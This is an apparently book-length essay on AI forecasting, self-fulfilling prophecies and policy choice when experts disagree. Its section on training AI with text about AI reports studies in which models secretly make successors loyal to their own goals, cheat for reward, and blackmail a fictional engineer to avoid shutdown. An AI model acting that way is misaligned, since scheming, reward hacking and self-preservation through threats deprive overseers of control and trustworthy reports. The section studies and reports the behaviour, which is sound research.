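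Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

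### Why good forecasters can still disagree about 2100

The Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views deserved more trust, but it found no correlation between people's accuracy and how worried they were about 2100.

Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, but both expect test scores to rise at the same rate for the next three years. Whatever happens in those years, they will get the same Brier score. The likelihood ratio between their views will be 1, so the results won't help an observer tell who is right about 2100. Something like this seems to have happened in the tournament, where the people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions.

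Some views of 2100 may still be better than others, despite the absence of a correlation. Most participants were about equally accurate, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and accuracy on hydrogen prices may be a poor guide to someone's understanding of AI. Although these scores can show that superforecasters were wrong about mathematics tests, they cannot yet show that superforecasters are wrong about extinction. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

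The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters whom it surveys repeatedly. The February 2026 survey asked when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's forecasting contest. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the answer that attracted the most attention, that the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI's progress on this question, although in 2022 they had been the more pessimistic group about AI's scores in mathematics. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, complained that the Institute's summary did not reflect the full report.

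### Grading AI 2027

A story is harder to score than a list of probabilities. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones provide specific hypotheses. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of being entirely right.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compares the pace of real events with the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the predicted 18 billion. The group estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the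 predicted pace, and judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

That figure depends on some choices. The group averaged within categories first, because 7 of its 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one on its published graph, which contained an error. The published graph is the fairer standard, because readers saw it in April 2025. Another low grade, for how much AI speeds up AI research, has little to do with events in 2025. AI Futures Project told a reader that it had since lowered its estimate of the starting point, partly because of a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

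Despite these problems, the predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong, and the group says its expected dates for advanced AI moved later during 2025. But the grades mostly concern the speed of progress in models, computing power and company finances. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of them, since their view is about adoption. The grades also don't test whether advanced AI would turn against people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

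### Can AI outpredict trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that bear more directly on their own worldview. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events, a claim Alexander had disputed. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think people are already near the limit at both tasks, so AI has little room to surpass them as it did in chess.

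On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, one man in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The questions covered topics such as oil prices, an outbreak of hantavirus and whether governments would restrict data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that forecasters on Metaculus had in July given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that cup.

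This is impressive, but it doesn't meet the terms of the prediction. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, the questions were not all geopolitical, and the cup was not a match against trained teams. A single cup, with only about 50 questions, also involves a lot of luck. Suppose an AI's Brier score is better than a person's by 0.01 on average, and the difference on any one question typically varies by about 0.1. Over 50 questions, chance alone would typically move the average difference by 0.1/√50, or about 0.014, which is more than the AI's real advantage. Detecting that advantage with reasonable confidence would take about 400 questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from Robert de Neufville's newsletter Telling the Future, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches, even though he works with an AI forecasting company.

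ForecastBench has many more questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. But the Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how accurate superforecasters would have been since then. It also said the results were more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

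Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. It also suggests that the AI systems may have copied prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reached a related conclusion from the contest's data. None of the 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price they were shown once he allowed for the number of comparisons. These questions are therefore a poor test of whether people or AI systems have better independent judgment.

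Small changes in wording could change when the prediction fails. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave a 60% chance that it would prove wrong by the end of November 2026, but his version compares AI with people who have no AI help, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor allowed simple automated tools. In AI as Normal Technology, they also argued in September 2025 that better AI can improve people's forecasts, raising the performance of both sides. This is reasonable, but if the human team may use an AI superforecaster, the prediction becomes nearly impossible to refute. A fair test would define in advance which tools are allowed and how large a lead counts as "meaningful".

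So far, AI has matched very good human forecasters on many short-range questions, which is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Their underlying idea of a limit will gain support if AI systems level off near the best people and lose support if they keep improving, which is why Astral Codex Ten calls forecasting a great test case. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander put the chance that AI will go far beyond people at about 70%. As evidence for a limit, he cites Daniel Reeves's finding that prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3% to 6%, which suggests that much of the remaining error may be unavoidable. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI as equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions. But experts Alexander spoke to still thought it worse than top superforecasters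 on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

### Can AI outpersuade them?

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a conversation on an unrelated subject did, and AI shifted it by a further 4.6 points.

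AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This counts against the idea that persuasion differs from chess, because here too computing speed seems to have given AI an advantage that training did not overcome.

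Getting someone to act against their own interest is different from changing their opinion about a policy, and the fourth experiment comes closer to testing it. People received a one-pound bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. If self-interest means keeping one's money, this result refutes the prediction. But people who give to charity often want to help, so a small gift is not against their interests in the ordinary sense. A clearer test would compare how well AI and skilled people can talk someone into a bad investment, though no researcher could ethically run it with large sums.

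When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Neither result clearly meets the stated terms, although persuasion comes closer. Even if both predictions failed, that would refute only part of the normal-technology worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up the idea that people perform near the limit at these tasks, which they use to argue against superintelligence. Their argument that institutions adopt technology slowly doesn't depend on that idea. Testing the adoption argument would require scored forecasts of how organisations use AI.

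### Words, questions and distance

To be scored, a forecast needs an outcome that people can recognise. *2025 in AI predictions* scored Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. Victor Taelin's forecast was easier to judge because he defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a particular kind of software as well as he could. He had offered to bet that his company would have it by the end of that year, which proved false. The persuasion tournament handled the same problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030. That question has a clear answer, but the answer depends partly on Bostrom's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would necessarily know, even afterwards, that AGI had been built.

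Whoever writes the questions decides which views scored forecasts can test. The tournament's most surprising AI results were all test scores, which matter a great deal to someone who expects AI to automate research but much less to someone who thinks adoption is the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes a similar point about people who expect human-level AI to take a long time. Some expect test scores to rise slowly, while others expect them to rise fast but don't think the tests measure the right thing. Scoring can show that the first group is wrong but not the second. People from both camps could write the questions together, but each would have to agree beforehand on what a bad result would mean for their own view.

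Scoring is weakest for rare and distant events. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 6% for extinction will score 0.0036 and a forecast of 1% will score 0.0001, which is a tiny difference. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be able to score either forecast. Without feedback, the way a question is asked can also change estimates enormously. A commenter on the Institute's announcement pointed out that when members of the public gave extinction risks as odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the Institute said that, in their personal view, specialists and superforecasters would be less affected.

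A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones, and people can use that doubt to protect their own views. In July 2026, Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with checks on data centres. One gave it 1% and the other 2.2%. People who share his concerns were putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the forecasters were not good at this kind of question. He had some grounds, because AI specialists had beaten superforecasters at predicting AI progress. But he admitted in Astral Codex Ten that he had rejected the forecasters "the first time they really challenge my worldview". Even the eventual outcome may not show whether he was right to reject them, because the chance of a treaty depends partly on how many people a forecast of 1% discourages.

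## When forecasts and categories change what they describe

Forecasting a 1% chance of a treaty between the United States and China may make one less likely by discouraging people from working for it. The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, but a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail.

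### A run on a sound bank

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false description of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the description true. His example is an imaginary bank in 1932 that is financially sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the queue alarms others. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank collapses within days. If it had already been insolvent, the rumour would only have exposed the insolvency.

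A depositor who joins the queue on the second day of a bank run is right that the bank is failing, and he wouldn't think so if there were no queue. His belief tracks the facts even though he is helping to produce them. The people who started the rumour were wrong, but as Merton noted, they will cite the collapse as proof that they were right from the beginning.

Merton was mainly interested in racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were shut out of unions and most other jobs took work that employers offered during strikes, which seemed to confirm the accusation. Merton's evidence that exclusion led to the strikebreaking is that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions later admitted Black workers. Other things changed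 in those decades too, but the unionists' theory would not have predicted the disappearance.

He didn't think that telling people the truth would be enough to stop such prophecies. An average of 635 American banks closed each year in the 1920s, rising to 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28 a year. Insurance doesn't explain the whole fall, since many of the weakest banks had already closed. But it removes the reason for a run, because even a depositor who believes the rumour will get his money back.

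### Can a published forecast still come true?

Merton mentioned in a footnote that a prophecy can also defeat itself. If people react to forecasts, it might seem that nobody could publish an accurate one about society. In 1954 Herbert Simon, who was writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that this doesn't follow. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their shared idea, which is to treat the outcome as a function of the published forecast:

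outcome = R(forecast)

A published forecast is accurate if R returns the same number, called a fixed point. At least one fixed point exists if the outcome stays within limits and R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. For example, if the outcome is a share between 0 and 1, it can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So if the forecast rises gradually from 0 to 1 and the outcome never jumps, the two must be equal at some point.

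Suppose an analyst forecasts the share of firms that will buy a new AI system, and that

share = 0.2 + 0.5 × forecast

A fifth of firms would buy it anyway, and every two percentage points in the forecast lead another 1% of firms to buy it. If she publishes 0.2, the share will be 0.3 and she will be wrong. If she publishes 0.4, the share will be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so she will be right. She could find this number without knowing the formula if similar situations kept coming up, by publishing the last share she saw each time. Starting from 0.2, she would see 0.3, then 0.35, then 0.375, and so on towards 0.4.

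Warnings, by contrast, make the events they predict less likely. Suppose the chance of an accident is 0.3 − 0.5 × forecast, because people take more care when the forecast is worse. The risk without any warning is 0.3, but publishing that figure cuts the risk to 0.15. The accurate forecast is 0.2, because publishing it results in a risk of 0.2. A forecaster who publishes 0.3 will look alarmist but will prevent more accidents than one who publishes 0.2.

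The 1954 result is more limited than it seems. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, so an accurate forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that statistically correct forecasts for a whole economy under uncertainty may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

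### Several futures, or none

There can also be more than one accurate forecast. Suppose firms want the AI system mainly if other firms will have it. If the forecast is below 0.3, a tenth of them buy it, and if it is above 0.7, nine-tenths do. In between, the share that buys is 0.1 + 2 × (forecast − 0.3).

| Published forecast | Share of firms that buy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
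| 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are all accurate. The 0.5 forecast is unstable, because a forecast of 0.51 leads to an outcome of 0.52, and a new forecast of 0.52 leads to 0.54. An analyst whom everyone believes can publish either 0.1 or 0.9 and be right. Her accuracy would not be evidence that she understood the market, because her forecast helped determine the outcome.

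Palacio-Vera's own model distinguishes people who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from people who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road. If everyone does what they expect others to do and fully believes the forecaster, an accurate public forecast is possible even when an accurate private one isn't. If enough people do the opposite, the forecaster's main difficulty is the usual one of working out what will happen.

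When a forecast can trigger an abrupt reaction, there may be no figure that stays accurate once published. For example, a regulator might block an AI product if the published chance of a serious accident reaches 10%. If the chance is 15% with the product on sale and 1% without it, publishing any figure below 10% makes the true chance 15%, and publishing 10% or more makes it 1%. Large crowds seldom react this abruptly, because people have different thresholds, but a single official following a rule does. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both figures, 15% if the regulator allows the product and 1% if not.

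### Moore's law as a schedule

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. In the early 1990s American chipmakers, later joined by foreign ones, began publishing a roadmap based on the trend, which set out what lens makers, chemical suppliers and others would have to deliver and when. Each supplier had a reason to meet its date, because everyone else was planning around it. Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies expected to lose business if they fell behind the predicted rate.

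The roadmap worked by coordinating the effort of thousands of engineers around a shared belief. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Effort wasn't always enough, though. The 2001 edition forecast that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but speeds levelled off at around 3 or 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated. Chips did gain the additional components the industry had planned for.

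The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente generalised this kind of story in 1993, arguing that technological promises turn into requirements. Once enough people accept that a technology will deliver something, funders ask for it, engineers have to work on it, and companies worry about being left out. In a 2006 review of the "sociology of expectations", Mads Borup, van Lente and two co-authors described how expectations attract money and allies before there is a product to sell. Such support isn't always enough, since clean hydrogen stayed expensive despite promises and subsidies. Most of the evidence consists of case histories, often of heavily promoted technologies, so it can't show how often promises come true because people believed them.

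### Option prices before and after 1987

Finance provides a case with better numbers. An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price up to a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, published the theory behind a formula for what an option should cost. A large options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. Donald MacKenzie, who also proposed the certainty trough, and Yuval Millo studied how prices there changed. In the first months, they often differed from the formula's prices by 30% or 40%. Traders then began carrying printed sheets of the formula's prices, buying options that were cheaper than the sheets indicated and selling those that were more expensive. Later in the decade the typical gap was about 2%.

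MacKenzie called this Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes. The term describes cases where people's use of a theory makes the world more like the theory. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists it among the later names for Merton's idea. But the formula might also have fitted prices better because it was correct. Trading became cheaper in those years, and competition pushes prices towards their correct values even if traders don't know the theory.

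The fit worsened after 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth. Traders can work backwards from an option's price to the size of the market fluctuations that the formula implies. If the formula is right, options that differ only in their fixed price should all give the same answer, and before the crash they roughly did. Afterwards, options that pay out only in a steep fall implied much larger fluctuations than the rest, and this pattern has lasted. MacKenzie also considered whether use of the theory had made it less true. Portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from the theory, led large investors to sell as prices fell. This may have deepened the crash, though nobody has established how much it contributed. In any case, years of widespread use had not made the formula's assumptions reliable.

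### Does belief in AGI drive the race to build it?

Fisher and Severini think a belief of this kind is at work in AI. They take the idea from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that superintelligence would bring such an advantage that people would do anything to be first. Companies and governments that consider AGI inevitable therefore have a strong reason to hurry. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was, though they offer no empirical test of this.

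An e-mail from Sam Altman to Elon Musk supports them well. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The e-mail became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman was trying to interest a rich backer who already worried about Google, so he may have chosen the argument to suit his reader. But there was hardly any money to be made from AGI in 2015, which makes it harder to explain OpenAI's founding by profit alone.

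Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) compares warnings about AI with the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. In it, Einstein told President Roosevelt that uranium bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The letter helped to start the American bomb project, though Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. This is good evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race, and that the race can continue after the belief is corrected. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that there was no German bomb to fear, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

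Today's AI race also has causes that don't require anyone to believe in AGI. A company that thought AGI was impossible would still want to sell the best coding assistant. Governments want AI for their armed forces. A competitor doesn't have to think AGI is inevitable either, since even a 20% chance that a rival will get a decisive advantage could be reason enough to race. Belief in inevitability matters mainly because it makes stopping look pointless, as it did in Altman's e-mail.

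Whether changing that belief would slow developers down depends on what they would do if they expected their rivals to hold back. If they would hold back too, their situation is like the market with two stable outcomes, and expectations help determine which one occurs. If each would gain by racing regardless of what the others did, persuading them that AGI is uncertain would do little to slow them. That would take a rule that changes their incentives, as deposit insurance does for depositors. The open letter from AI company employees about pacing development suggests that many of these employees would prefer to slow down together, but they don't set their companies' budgets.

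### Training AI on text about AI

In all these cases, many other things changed along with beliefs. Researchers who train language models can change only the description and measure the effect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that text predicting that AI will be hard to align might teach models to behave that way, and suggested filtering out such "AI doom" data.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text without material about AI or hostile non-human minds, which made up about 9% of it. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the data. AI systems misbehaved in one version's documents and behaved well in the other's.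 The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, based on *AI 2027*, the model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The situations were split into two groups, and the invented documents covered situations like those in the first group but not the second.

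| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect that carried over to other situations. The evidence about bad stories is weaker. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points and had no effect on the other questions. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51% doesn't show a settled tendency to misbehave. Removing text about AI lowered the rate, but it removed neutral and favourable text as well as negative text.

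After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good stories. The model trained on bad stories ended up doing better than the ordinary one, though the harm persisted in some versions that were given those stories only late in training. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each version, and choosing between two written answers is very different from carrying out a plan.

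Two studies from Anthropic used larger models. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents saying that Claude, the company's model, often cheats to get high scores, without showing how. In their largest model the rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents saying that Claude never cheats lowered it to 3.5%. One of the other models showed no increase, and realistic post-training removed or weakened most of the effects. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used a test in which an earlier Claude had blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

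The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't establish that cause. Good stories can improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories didn't cause the problem, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour to nearly zero by training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas, in which no AI had to decide how to act.

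### Is this looping?

In Ian Hacking's looping effect, classifying people changes them, and then the classification has to change too. The experiments cover only the first step, and in an unusual form, because text about existing models changes a later model. Hacking also required that people be aware of being classified, but training doesn't depend on such awareness. In this respect, models are more like dog breeds, which change without knowing how they are classified, than like patients, who can react to a diagnosis.

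Some people have begun to reconsider what they write about AI. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a response to Hu and colleagues, advises against publicly discussing AI threats that are especially novel or catastrophic. This advice is meant to prevent the behaviour, whereas Hacking's psychiatrists revised a diagnosis that no longer fitted their patients. To look for a full loop, researchers could train a model, add honest reports of its behaviour to the next model's training text, and repeat this for several generations. It would be looping if "misaligned" eventually stopped being a useful description of what the models did. For now, "self-fulfilling prophecy" is the better name for the effect, and the evidence is stronger for hopeful prophecies than for gloomy ones.

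### What forecasters can still get wrong

When forecasts affect outcomes, what happens depends on what people believe, but how it depends on their beliefs is still a fact. In the first example, publishing 0.2 leads to 0.3 whether or not the analyst expects it, and being confident in 0.2 would not make it accurate. Researchers can sometimes measure this dependence, as Tice and colleagues did for training text. The measurement may soon go out of date, since people can learn how forecasts influence them and start to react differently, but that doesn't make it subjective.

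Of the three standards of objectivity, successful prediction is weakened the most, because a forecaster can be right by having caused the outcome. Forecasts that specify what people will do can help. When Scott Alexander's AI forecasters gave the treaty a chance of about 1%, he could have asked for one figure if its supporters gave up and another if they kept working. If both had been about 1%, the risk of discouraging supporters would not have been a reason to ignore the forecasts, but if the second had been 10%, supporters would have had good reason to continue.

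## Assessing AI risk when experts' models conflict

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before their advisers agree on whether it will spread slowly, as electricity did, or soon escape human control. They can average the advisers' probabilities, work with a range, choose the policy they would regret least, or decide now what evidence would make them act later. They can use any of these methods without first deciding which frame is right, but the disagreement tends to recur when they apply the method.

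### What an average leaves out

In 2023, sceptics and worried specialists debated AI risk for eight weeks. Their initial median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 0.1% and 25%, respectively. The ordinary average is 12.6%, but some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.8%. So people who agree to average the estimates still have to choose between methods whose results differ by a factor of seven.

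Neither group had a model in which the risk is 12.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in AI as Normal Technology that mixing their worldview with the one behind *AI 2027* could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". That is a stronger objection to basing a compromise policy on the number than to the number itself, because someone who thinks each group equally likely to be right can consistently put the risk at 12.6%. Both groups might advise against the compromise policy. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of freely available AI models, which they think would make society safer if AI is a normal technology but could release a superintelligence if it isn't.

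They also object to using probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record or precise model. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates. But a government that refuses to state a probability still has to choose a policy, and that policy will make sense only if the risk lies within some range.

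### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026) proposed reporting such a range in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In his first example, you have seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. All three unseen sides might also have stars, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. If someone insisted on a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

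For AI risk, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Then

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Ignorance drops out of the last formula, so a single probability can't show how much an expert doesn't know. Lohn shows that the two groups of 2023 could even have had the same belief in a catastrophe:

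| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

With these invented figures, the groups would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that the real groups differed only in these ways, since the concerned group also cited evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody asked the questions that would settle it. He recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is on each side.

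Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another 20%. If both are undecided about the rest, Lohn's calculation gives a combined belief of 32%, because each has some reason to expect a catastrophe and neither has a reason against it. If both instead assign the rest to safety, the combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on how the analyst treats conflict. Both calculations assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts read many of the same papers. Logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging that Lohn suggests for experts who share evidence, gives 17% in the second case.

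Lohn admits that having several methods with such different results is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had less practice estimating belief than probability. A range may also be too wide to help anyone decide. The concerned group's range in the table runs from 0.05% to 99.85%, so officials could cite the top to justify strict controls or the bottom to justify doing nothing.

### The policy with the smallest regret

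In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage described a rule that gives a definite answer without probabilities. A policy's regret under a model is the loss it would bring if that model were right, minus the smallest loss any available policy would bring. The government chooses the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest. In this example, the losses are invented, and "resilience" means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it.

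| Policy | Loss if AI is normal | Loss if superintelligence comes | Regret if normal | Regret if superintelligence | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 2 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Resilience | 8 | 50 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Strict limits | 40 | 20 | 38 | 0 | 38 |

Resilience wins with a worst regret of 30. But suppose the loss from strict limits is only 25 if AI is normal, perhaps because companies adapt. Strict limits then win, with a worst regret of 23. They also win if the original loss of 40 is right but resilience works less well against a superintelligence, with a loss of 60 instead of 50. People who accept the rule can therefore continue their old dispute by arguing about the losses. This is still some progress, because economists can study what limits on AI would cost without deciding what AI will become.

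The rule has a stranger weakness, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options comes out best. Suppose somebody adds a worldwide ban on advanced AI, with a loss of 90 if AI is normal and 5 if superintelligence comes. Its worst regret is 88, so nobody would choose it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss under superintelligence from 20 to 5, which raises the worst regret of resilience to 45. The worst regret of strict limits stays at 38, so strict limits now come out best.

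Disagreement over probabilities may be less of an obstacle than it seemed. With the original losses, resilience has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of superintelligence is between about 11% and 52%, so advisers who put it at 15% and 50% could both choose resilience. *AI preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, takes a less formal approach and identifies twenty policy options that perform well across five AI scenarios.

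### Resilience and its opponents

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience partly because some measures help whichever model is right. They call these "no regret" policies and include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a stronger free press. The label isn't quite accurate in Savage's sense of regret, since the money could have gone elsewhere, but the regret is probably small. They would promote competition and open models more cautiously, and be ready to change course.

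In their May 2026 Knight Institute follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. They argue that such limits would be costly and would not remain effective. Controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy, and was feasible partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. Nothing comparable limits access to AI, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Governments would have to keep tightening their controls to prevent dangerous abilities from spreading. By contrast, people defended themselves against early internet worms by paying for reports of security flaws and patching software faster, without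 restricting access to computers.

Their arguments raise both of the table's losses from strict limits. But some of what they concede raises the losses from resilience. They don't expect the transition to be smooth, and they say schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Resilience also needs many agencies to work together, which they say the American government is bad at. Most of their examples concern people who misuse AI. Better security might also have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but experts disagree about whether it would stop a much more capable system.

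### Waiting for evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They propose funding research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, since little is known about this, and requiring more monitoring of AI's use and failures. The AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it includes only incidents that journalists chose to cover.

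The invented losses show both why this could be valuable and why it could go wrong. A government that gives superintelligence a 30% chance does best with resilience, which has an expected loss of 20.6. If it could learn the truth before acting, its expected loss would be only

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4

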